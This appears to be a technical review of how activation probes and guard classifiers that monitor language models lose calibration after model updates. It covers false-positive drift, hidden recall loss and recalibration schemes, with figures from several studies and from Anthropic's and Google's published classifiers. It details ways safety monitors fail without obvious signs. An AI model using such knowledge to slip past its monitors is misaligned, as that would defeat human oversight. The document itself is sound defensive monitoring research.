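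A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in recall at a strict false-positive limit. Across all updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The high-stakes probes lost 0.014 in AUROC but nearly 12 points of recall. These recall figures are rough because each test set contained at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit allows only one false positive. They also apply only if the operator resets the threshold for the updated model, so they don't measure how the probes perform at the old threshold.

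Most of the information that the probes used was still present after fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations in 42 combinations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan could also partly predict which probes would degrade. A prediction model's estimates for a type of update left out of its training data had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. An operator with many probes could use such predictions to decide which to test first.

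### Drift simulated with random noise

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on the last-token activations of two Qwen models, using 10,000 online comments. When they added a small amount of random noise to the activations, AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence might not have noticed the failure.

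The experiment adds noise to the activations instead of updating the model, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently. A noise level of 0.02 also turns the activations by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree the paper states. The paper's formula adds noise of that size to each of 896 activations separately, so the total length of the noise is 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, compared with 1 for the original activations.

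A rotation of that size does not always destroy the ranking. In Tsatsos's models, distillation rotated individual prompts' activations by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, calculated from the cosines he reports, and his probes still worked. This is probably because a real update moves similar prompts in similar ways, so harmful prompts stay on the same side of harmless ones, while random noise moves each text independently. Sahoo and colleagues also tried shifting every text by the same small vector. Their formula implies that this should have left the order almost unchanged, yet they report a similar collapse, which is hard to explain.

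The paper also argues that instruction tuning makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate, but it compares a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to a chat model with 4 billion, so the difference may come from size rather than tuning. Studies that compare models of the same size suggest the opposite. Tsatsos trained new probes on the eight successors, and all of them ranked XSTest prompts slightly better than the base model's probe, by 0.003 to 0.052. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that, for each OLMo-3 model, new probes for telling true statements from false ones made fewer errors after post-training than before.

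### A threshold set for 1% false positives

Shire and Kim measured how probes perform at the old threshold after the language model is updated. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts and chose the layer where it best ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones on the old model. They then set the threshold T so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts scored at or above it, and ran new harmless and harmful prompts through the old and updated models with the same probe, layer and threshold. The preprint covers 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two of the updates were tested on two datasets each, making 18 cases. Because T depends on which harmless prompts are used to set it, the researchers randomly redivided the harmless prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results.

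The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. The table shows these eleven cases. Each ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | Test data | Ratio, 1% target | Ratio, 5% target | Recall at the 1% threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
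| The same | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 3.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tune | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B base to Llama 3.1 8B base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
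| Llama 3 8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 54.1% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41.1% → 53.5% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 1.6 | 69.6% → 79.8% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

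In the other seven cases, the ratio at the 1% target was between 0.78 and 1.58. Four of the ten increases are borderline because the range of results over the 1,000 divisions includes a ratio of 2.

The false-positive rate rose most for Mistral 7B on Aegis 2.0, from 1.01% to 15.12%, a factor of about 15. (The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the separate divisions.) AUROC fell by only 0.0058. With the traffic from an earlier section, a million harmless texts and 1,000 harmful ones, the updated system would catch 791 harmful texts instead of 396. But it would also raise about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, or roughly 360 more for each additional harmful text caught.

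The opposite happened when Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2. Recall fell from 0.738 to 0.365, so the probe missed almost two-thirds of the harmful prompts. An operator who watched only AUROC would have seen it fall only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. The number of flags would have been a much clearer sign. The probe's scores for harmless prompts fell too, so with the same traffic, total flags would drop from nearly 11,000 to under 1,000.

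None of the 18 probes met Duan's criteria for a big drop or an operational failure. Duan's own results were worse, and the gap remains when Shire and Kim fine-tune a model with LoRA themselves. Their nine fine-tunes lowered AUROC by a median of 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037. They say they can't explain the difference. The choice of layer may be part of it, since Duan counted six layers equally and Shire and Kim report only the best one. At other layers, their probes lost as much as 0.106 AUROC. Their probes were also trained on more than five times as many prompts as Duan's.

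A more complex probe has the same problem. Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network in the nine cases from the first part of their study. The false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probe.

### Results at a looser target

With a threshold set for 5% false positives, the rate at least doubled in five cases, compared with ten at the 1% target, and at least halved in the same one case. In the five cases that no longer doubled, the rate rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% target and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%. The earlier tests of thresholds applied to other data would also lead one to expect a smaller factor at 5%.

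A smaller ratio can still mean more false alarms. Moving from the base to the chat version of Llama 3.1 raised the false-positive rate by about 1 percentage point at the 1% target and about 4 points at the 5% target. An operator whose reviewers can handle only a fixed number of flags might find the larger increase harder to manage.

Shire and Kim also compared each miss with the imprecision that a threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts has even before the model is updated. The updated model clearly missed the target by more than the old one in only two of the seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0 when the target was 1%, but in six when it was 5%. The threshold is more precise at 5%, but Shire and Kim find that this does not fully explain the difference.

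### What changed along with the model

Eight of the ten increases are among the nine cases in the first part of the study. The other two, and the only decrease, are among the nine cases in the second part. The two parts differ in several ways, so the study can't establish that turning a base model into a chatbot is what disturbs a probe, or that later updates are mostly safe.

| | First part | Second part |
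|---|---|---|
| Updates | Mostly base model to chat model | Between chat models, or between stages of chat training |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Usually the chat model's own template |
| Test data | Mostly Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix |
| Harmless prompts setting T | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The dataset is probably not the main reason. The two updates tested on both datasets increased false positives on both, though by more on Aegis 2.0. The prompt format is a more serious concern, because in both of the second part's increases, the model's input text changed along with its weights. Llama 3.1's template adds a default system message, and the OLMo 2 base model received raw text while its successor received text in a chat template. When Shire and Kim read the activations at the last position of the template instead of averaging over the user's message, neither update increased false positives, and the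 Llama update cut them by at least half. They also chose the layer again for this test, so the reading position may not be the only cause of the change.

Operators have to test a template change as part of the update, but it leaves the cause of any change in results uncertain. The cause is less uncertain for the largest decrease, because Mistral's prompt format stayed the same between versions 0.1 and 0.2, although two settings that govern how the model handles long texts changed along with the weights. Running the same Mistral model on two kinds of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value.

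Later stages of chat training moved the threshold less. OLMo 2's first fine-tune raised false positives almost sixfold, but the next two stages changed them by only about 5% each. Shire and Kim describe a similar result from a concurrent anonymous study, *The Base Case* (2026), which tested probes across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. The probes kept their ranking while the threshold drifted, and updates to a chat-trained model moved it less than updates to the base model.

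### The same model fine-tuned on different data

Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes give a cleaner comparison, because the starting model, prompt format and test data are the same throughout. They trained Mistral 7B on either general instructions from the Alpaca dataset or safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF, then measured how far the false-positive rate was from its 1% target. After 25 training steps, the rate was off by an average factor across layers of about 1.6 with the general data and about 10 with the safety data. After 100 steps, the factors were about 1.4 and 4.6.

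The safety data changed the probe's scores more than the general data did, mostly because of the direction in which it moved the activations. After 25 steps, the average harmless prompt had moved 29 units with the general data and 51 with the safety data, measured in standardised activations. Almost all of this movement was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score. The general data moved the average harmless prompt about 0.04 units along the weights towards "harmless", while the safety data moved it about 2 units towards "harmful".

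Shire and Kim suggest that safety training may lead a model to treat more prompts as potentially harmful, which would raise the probe's scores, but they haven't established this as the cause. They trained each version only once, so the exact factors may vary between runs. The damage was greatest after 25 training steps, not 400, so an operator can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless to the probe.

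### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

The average false-positive rate can also change little while the probe flags many more harmless borderline prompts. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate on WildGuardMix rose by only 17%, but at the same threshold the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. These prompts probably score closer to the threshold than most harmless ones, so a small shift in scores pushes more of them over it.

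The change can be very large. At one layer of Mistral 7B, the probe flagged 5% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts for the base model and 48% for the chat model.

Tsatsos found the same thing with a different threshold, the probe's default of zero. He tested it on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe. Probes flagged 29% to 42% of these on the four base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. AUROC on OR-Bench rose or fell by at most 0.042. Tsatsos concludes from the AUROC results that operators can reuse a probe after such an update, but this holds only for the probe's ranking of prompts. He also notes that thresholds need resetting for each new dataset, a problem described earlier for classifiers under a strict false-positive limit.

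### A shift and a stretch

Shire and Kim explain most of the changes by the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. If these scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that 1% of them reach lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless prompts reach it. If the update also increases the standard deviation by 20%, the distance becomes 1.83 / 1.2 = 1.52 of the new standard deviations, and 6.4% reach the threshold.

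| Change in harmless scores | Distance from mean to threshold | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 1.83 | 3.4% |
| Spread widens by 20% | 1.94 | 2.6% |
| Both | 1.52 | 6.4% |
| Mean falls by 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.2% |

The same arithmetic shows how Mistral's false-positive rate could rise to 15% while its AUROC hardly changed. If the spread of scores in each group stayed the same, the harmless scores must have risen by about 1.3 within-group standard deviations, and the increase in recall implies that the harmful scores rose by about 1.1. Because the two groups rose by similar amounts, most harmful prompts still scored above most harmless ones.

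A shift of this size also moves many borderline prompts away from the threshold and others close to it, so an evaluator has to select near-threshold prompts again before measuring agreement on the new model.

Real scores do not follow an exact bell curve, so Shire and Kim's model starts from the actual old scores. It maps each old score x to

μ(1) + (x − μ(0)) × σ(1) / σ(0)

where μ(0) and σ(0) are the mean and standard deviation before the update and μ(1) and σ(1) are those after it. It then counts how many mapped scores reach T. If this matches the real number, the update has done little to the harmless scores beyond shifting and stretching them.

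The researchers recorded their predictions for the second part of the study before they had its results. The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. Most of these rates had barely changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the predictions were correct for 17 (77%). Accounting for the change in spread as well as the shift improved these predictions, since a simpler version that ignores the change in spread was correct for only 9.

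The model explains a change only after it has happened, because it uses scores from the updated language model on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces.

### Checks that need no new labels

An operator can use the same idea to check a threshold with only the stored harmless prompts originally used to set it. After an update, the operator scores these prompts again and estimates the false-positive rates before and after from the two bell curves. Shire and Kim's check raises an alarm if the estimated rate has at least doubled or has fallen by at least half. In the example above, an estimated rise from 1% to 3.4% would trigger it.

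They compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first part of the study. In about 103 of these, the false-positive rate on separate test prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged combinations that it flags | Undamaged combinations that it clears |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate doubles or halves | 91.8% | 89.8% |
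| Counted false-positive rate doubles or halves | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The rule based on AUROC, which uses two of Duan's criteria, misses nearly everything because the ranking mostly survived the update. Unlike the other three, it also requires labelled harmful prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general statistical test, is too sensitive because it reacts to any change in the distribution of scores, including changes that don't affect the threshold.

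Counting how many stored prompts reach the threshold works about as well as estimating the rate from two bell curves, even though the estimate uses all 1,000 scores and the count depends on the few near or above the threshold. An operator can therefore use the simpler method, counting. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable with samples of this size, because the "true" change is also estimated from a limited number of test prompts.

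The results would be less favourable for an operator whose updates rarely cause damage. If one update in ten moved the threshold seriously, the estimated-rate check would catch about nine in ten of those updates, but about half of its alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be tolerable if an alarm only led to a closer look. The check also did poorly on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it caught about a third of the damaged layers, though few of that model's layers were damaged.

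Comparing the old and new models' activations directly is a less reliable way to tell whether the threshold still holds. On a standard 0-to-1 similarity measure, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were at least 0.993 similar at every layer tested, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. This can happen because the measure weights changes in all directions equally, while the probe's score depends on only one direction.

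An operator can't tell from harmless prompts alone how much recall has changed. Recall rose in all ten cases where false positives at least doubled and fell in the one case where they at least halved, but the size of the change varied a great deal. The updates from Llama 3.1 base to Llama 3.1 chat and from Llama 3 chat to Llama 3.1 chat both slightly more than doubled false positives, yet recall rose by 12 points in one case and 7 in the other. To measure recall at the old threshold, an operator also has to keep a set of labelled harmful prompts and rescore them.

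## Recalibrating the threshold at each release

An operator who finds that an update has moved a threshold can set a new one from the updated classifier's scores. This is easy for one classifier with one threshold, but harder for a developer whose customers have all chosen their own thresholds, because each customer would have to choose again at every release.

### Scores tied to a false-positive rate

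Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes changing the scores instead of the thresholds. In AI security, which Berlin works on at Cisco, developers often retrain classifiers to keep up with new attacks, and retraining usually changes the scores. His method converts each release's raw scores to a common scale, on which a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate.

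| Calibrated score | Share of harmless samples that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

A customer could block texts that score 0.5 or higher, raise an alert at 0.3 or higher, and send anything above 0.1 for a further check, then keep these thresholds for every later release.

To build the scale, the developer scores a large sample of harmless texts with the new release and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. If the sample has 64,000 texts, 0.1% of them reach the 64th-highest raw score, so that score becomes 0.5, and the 640th-highest becomes 0.3. Suppose the 64th-highest raw score is 0.82 in one release and 0.97 in the next. Both become 0.5, but a customer who had kept a raw threshold of 0.82 would get more false alarms from the new release.

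Between the values in the table, the calibrated score changes evenly with the logarithm of the rate. If q is the share of harmless samples that reach a raw score, then for q between 0.1% and 1% the calibrated score is

c = −0.1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(q)

so a raw score that 0.3% of harmless samples reach becomes about 0.40. Berlin estimates q from a text's rank k among n samples as (k − 0.3175) / (n + 0.365), because k/n slightly overstates the share of new texts that will score as high. For the 64th of 64,000 samples, this changes q by only half a percent of its value.

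The method needs only harmless texts, which are plentiful and change more slowly than attacks. But a calibrated score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of harm. In the earlier example with a million harmless outputs and 1,000 harmful ones, every output flagged at the 0.1% false-positive limit would score at least 0.5 on Berlin's scale, but only 16.5% of them were harmful. So an operator can't use these scores as probabilities in Elkan's rule. If a new release separates harmful texts better, a larger share of its flags will be harmful, even though the false-positive rate at 0.5 is the same.

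### How many harmless samples the scale needs

Berlin derives a rule for the size of the sample. Each harmless text either reaches the threshold or does not. If the true false-positive rate is p, the rate measured on n texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and its 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. When p is small, 1 − p is close to one, so the interval extends about 2√(p/n). A developer who wants the rate to within a fraction r of its value sets

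2√(p/n) = r × p

and solves for n:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

For a rate within 25% of 0.1%, p is 0.001 and r is 0.25, which gives 64,000 harmless samples. The actual rate would then usually lie between 0.075% and 0.125%.

| Target false-positive rate | Within 50% either way | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |
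| Samples expected above the threshold | 16 | 64 | 400 |

The last row is n × p, which equals 4/r² for any target. Precision therefore depends only on how many harmless samples score above the threshold. When Shire and Kim set a 1% threshold on 1,000 harmless prompts, about ten scored above it, so the true rate could differ from the target by roughly 60% either way. With 5,000 prompts, the margin was about 28%.

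A comparison between two releases includes the sampling error of both. If a developer calibrates each release on a separate sample of 64,000 texts, the ratio of their true rates at a score of 0.5 can easily be off by a third. Scoring the same sample with both releases reduces this error, as long as they give their highest scores to many of the same harmless texts.

A threshold set this way gives a false-positive rate above the target about half the time. An operator with a firm limit can use a method by Tong and colleagues, which Berlin cites, to choose which ranked score becomes the threshold, so that the actual false-positive rate has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding the limit. With 1,000 harmless samples and a 1% limit, keeping that probability below 5% means setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. This lowers the target rate to about 0.5%, but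 the classifier catches fewer harmful texts. With 64,000 samples and a 0.1% limit, the operator can use the 51st-highest score, and the reduction in harmful texts caught is smaller.

### A test on credit-card fraud

Berlin tested the method on credit-card transactions, not on text. He trained a logistic-regression model to detect fraud, built the scale from 59,706 legitimate transactions, and measured false-positive rates on 139,315 others. The table's last column, calculated from these sample sizes, shows how far chance alone would usually move the measured rate from its target.

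| Target rate | Measured rate | Error relative to target | Usual range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | ±3% |
| 1% | 1.023% | 2.3% | ±10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | ±31% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7% | ±98% |

The errors are small, but at the strict targets one could expect much larger errors from another sample. At 0.01%, the measured rate is based on 13 transactions, and Berlin gives an exact 95% interval of 0.0050% to 0.0160%. The test therefore shows no fault in the method, but it doesn't show that errors at 0.01% will usually be as low as 7%.

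The test shows that the scale still fits new transactions from the same source, but it did not cover successive releases because Berlin trained the detector only once. The scale should also keep its meaning after retraining, because the developer rebuilds it for each release, but this is inferred from the method's design, not from an experiment. The scale's meaning also depends on harmless traffic staying much the same. If a chatbot gains many chemistry students as users, the false-positive rate at every score may rise even though the classifier is unchanged.

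Many guard models would also have a problem with tied scores that Berlin largely avoided in fraud detection. He chose logistic regression because the scores of an alternative detector saturated at a false-positive rate of around 0.1%. Even so, he reports that 24 legitimate transactions in his test shared the highest score, which would make 0.04% the lowest possible rate above zero. This is hard to reconcile with his result for the same transactions at 0.01%, which corresponds to about six of them. For a guard model, building the scale from the difference between the two logits would avoid many such ties, as it does when choosing borderline texts by rank.

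The scale does not improve a weak classifier. Berlin's detector caught 83% of fraud at the 0.1% rate, but a detector that caught almost none could have had an equally accurate scale. He recommends that developers compare how much each candidate release detects at the same false-positive rate before choosing one to ship.

### Resetting a probe's threshold

Shire and Kim came closer to testing successive releases. The first part of their study covered seven updates, two of which they tested on two datasets, making nine cases. In each case, they kept the probe unchanged, ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new language model, and reset the probe's threshold so that at most 1% of the prompts reached it. The false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target. When they used 1,000 fresh harmless prompts instead of the stored ones, it was 0.96 to 1.02 times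 the target.

These figures are averages over 200 random divisions of the prompts, so they show that the reset does not consistently raise or lower the rate. But an operator resets the threshold only once per update, and by Berlin's rule, a single reset with 1,000 prompts can miss a 1% target by about 60% of its value.

To reset the threshold, the operator runs the stored prompts through the updated model once. The operator has to keep the prompts because their old scores don't apply to the new model. The prompts also have to resemble those used to set the original threshold. Shire and Kim report that *The Base Case*, the concurrent study of probes across training stages, found that using harmless prompts from other kinds of traffic left the rate off target. Harmful texts in the reference set raise the threshold and so lower detection.

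After Mistral 7B was updated from base to chat, the probe detected less than before, even with its threshold reset. Recall at the 1% target fell from 0.396 to 0.351 on Aegis 2.0 and from 0.713 to 0.626 on WildGuardMix. In the other updates, recall after the reset stayed close to the old level or rose. AUROC fell by only 0.006 on Aegis 2.0, but it averages over all thresholds, and the ranking worsened more among the highest-scoring prompts, which matter most at a strict limit.

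In traffic with a million harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones, resetting the threshold after this update would cause about 141,000 fewer false alarms than keeping the old threshold, but it would also miss 440 more harmful prompts. Most operators would probably accept this, since they chose the 1% target to limit false alarms. Operators used to the higher detection rate should know that the reset lowers it.

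Shire and Kim also tried repairs that keep the threshold and adjust the probe's input activations. One repair recalculates the means and standard deviations used to standardise them. When they did this with the probe's training prompts, half of which were harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With live traffic, 1% of which was harmful, it was 5 to 24 times the target, which was worse than no repair in eight of nine cases. This is probably because a typical harmless prompt is well to the safe side of the average in a half-harmful set, but close to the average in a set that is almost all harmless. Recalculating with live traffic therefore moves the prompt's standardised activations, and so its score, towards the threshold.

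Another repair maps the new model's activations back to the old model's. According to Shire and Kim, Duan found that it repaired all 111 badly degraded combinations in a targeted test, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC above 0.70. In Shire and Kim's own tests, the mapping preserved the ranking, which had not needed repair, but often failed to keep the false-positive rate on target. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. An operator who uses such a map still has to check the threshold.

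### Thresholds set from unlabelled traffic

An operator who has not stored any harmless prompts might use current traffic instead, for example by keeping the share of flagged prompts constant. If the old threshold flagged the top 1.4% of prompts, the operator sets the new one to do the same. In Shire and Kim's tests, this kept false-positive rates between 0.98 and 1.09 times the target, as long as 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update.

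It fails when the harmful share changes. When that share rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate in the seven Aegis 2.0 cases fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target, and recall fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%. The table shows how this happens with 100,000 prompts and a probe that starts with 40% recall. For simplicity, the last column assumes that the probe would still have 40% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

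| | 1% harmful | 5% harmful, same share flagged | 5% harmful, threshold kept at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 990 | 290 | 950 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 400 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| All flags | 1,390 | 1,390 | 2,950 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 600 | 3,900 | 3,000 |

Because the rule fixes the number of flags, the threshold has to rise when there are more harmful prompts. This keeps the reviewers' workload constant but makes the classifier less sensitive. In Shire and Kim's tests with 25% harmful traffic, recall fell below 7%.

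Barrios and Barrios tested an even simpler rule in November 2026, which flags every case that scores above the average of its batch. They applied it to fixed models that judge a picture and a request together, not to successive releases. Their benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. On the chat part of MSSBench, the rule raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B from 69.8% to 76.9% and that of LFM2.5-VL-3B from 72.8% to 79.0%. The best single threshold, which requires labels to find, would have given 79.0% and 79.1%. The rule recovered 77% and 99% of the possible gain for these two models, which were the best at ranking the chat cases.

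The benefit shrank when fewer cases were unsafe. For models that ranked reasonably well, the table shows the median share of the possible gain that the rule recovered in batches of 128 cases.

| Benchmark | Half of the cases unsafe | One in ten unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench chat | 65.9% | 30.8% |
| HoliSafe | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| VSCBench | 18.0% | −9.9% |

The negative figure means the rule did worse than the models' default threshold. In a batch of only unsafe cases, the rule flagged only about half, even with the averaged scores of two models. It would probably also flag about half of a batch of only safe cases, because the average lies somewhere in the middle of the scores. The rule is therefore useless for a chatbot whose traffic is 99.9% harmless.

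With labeled cases, Barrios and Barrios could set a threshold that missed about 10% of unsafe cases, regardless of how much of the batch was unsafe. But that threshold let through only 20% to 65% of the safe cases, depending on the benchmark, because the models did not rank the cases well enough to control both kinds of error.

The researchers had more success with a separate threshold for each request. VSCBench pairs every request with three safe and three unsafe pictures, and they set the threshold at the average score of those six. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, by 6.8 points more than the same rule did on groups of pictures drawn from different requests. Subtracting each request's average from its scores also raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.834, which adjusting a single threshold cannot do. An operator would rarely have such a group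 of comparable cases, and the researchers did not test groups in which every picture was safe.

### Equal rates with different flags

Even when a new threshold exactly restores the old false-positive rate, many users can get a different verdict. Suppose two releases each flag 1,000 of the same 100,000 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 1%. If both releases flag 600 of the same prompts, each also flags 400 that the other does not. The update therefore changes the verdict on 800 harmless prompts, although the false-positive rate stays the same.

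| | New release flags | New release passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release flags | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Old release passes | 400 | 98,600 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The churn is only 0.8% of harmless prompts, but 40% of the old false alarms have disappeared and an equal number of new ones have appeared. If the two releases shared no false alarms, 2,000 prompts would change classification, and both false-positive rates would still be 1%. Users who sent the 400 newly flagged prompts may find that the chatbot refuses a request it answered the day before.

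The flag rate for a topic can also change while the overall rate stays the same. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 prompts are about medicine. The old release might flag 100 of these and 900 others, while the new one flags 300 medical prompts and 700 others. The overall rate is still 1%, but the rate for medical prompts has risen from 2% to 6%.

An operator that already has a set of harmless prompts can make both comparisons without new labels. It runs each release on those prompts at that release's reset threshold, then counts how many verdicts changed overall and within each topic.

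### Labels for detection and borderline texts

The operator still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure detection. Running the same prompts through both releases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old release catches 396 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the new one catches 351, the same rates as in the Mistral update. If each release were tested on a different set of prompts, the 4.5-point drop would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points. If both were tested on the same set, and the new release missed 100 prompts that the old one caught and caught 55 that the old one missed, the margin would be about 2.4 points.

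Testing the release on an old set of harmful prompts shows only whether it still catches old kinds of harm. Berlin calibrates on harmless texts because attacks change quickly, and an operator has to add recent harmful prompts to the labelled set for the same reason.

Measuring near-threshold agreement on the new release also requires some new labels. Suppose an evaluator labels the 100 texts just above the threshold and the 100 just below it for each release. If 120 of the new release's 200 texts were already in the old set, their labels remain valid as long as the policy stays the same, so only 80 texts need labels. If the update also changes the language model whose outputs the classifier scores, all 200 texts are new and need labels.

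At a strict limit, an evaluator can learn little about detection from this sample. In the earlier example with one harmful output per 1,000 harmless ones, only about 2% of the flags just below the strictest threshold were correct. The evaluator would expect two harmful outputs among 100 such flags, too few to tell whether the number has doubled or halved in the new release. The labelled harmful prompts measure detection better, while the sample near the threshold is more useful for finding which kinds of harmless text the new release has begun to flag.

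### What developers disclose about deployed classifiers

Developers have published some details of how they choose thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes two classifiers that guard a chatbot, one reading the user's input and the other the chatbot's output. Both learn from examples that a language model writes to match a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The output classifier scores the answer after every word or part of a word, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

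The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks on a test set while meeting three limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. On single questions from WildChat, the total false-positive rate could not exceed 5%. These limits apply to the whole system, so retraining either classifier would require rechecking both thresholds.

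In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, the chemical weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. By Berlin's rule, a rate based on 19 cases is accurate only to within about 46% either way, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. A sample this size can rule out a large increase in refusals, but it can't show whether one release refuses slightly more than the last.

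Refusal rates depend on the policy as well as the release. Sharma and colleagues used the same method with a different constitution and report a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap suggests that changing the policy can affect refusals more than many retrainings would. A developer who publishes one refusal rate per release should also state whether the policy changed.

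Sharma and colleagues also say they recalibrated their thresholds when they improved an earlier version of the system. At the same time, they expanded the list of permitted topics, added more varied training data and replaced the underlying Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The later system refused much less, but it isn't clear from this comparison how much of the drop came from the new thresholds. The figures date from January 2025 and do not describe the classifiers on Anthropic's current models.

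*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google researchers trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false positives and misses, rather than starting from a fixed false-positive limit. They gave the greatest weight to false alarms about prompts unrelated to cyberattacks. This resembles Elkan's rule, which also sets the threshold by how serious each kind of error is. If Google applied the method again after an update, the new threshold could have a different false-positive rate, and choosing it would require labelled harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

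To avoid tuning the thresholds to the test data, the researchers chose them on short prompts and tested them on other data, including long prompts and conversations with several turns. The results therefore reflect some of the mismatch an operator meets after deployment, but not the effect of updating Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a system that sends borderline prompts to a language model. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is at or above an upper one, and otherwise leaves the verdict to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the researchers note wide error bars. They also report that combining a probe with Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

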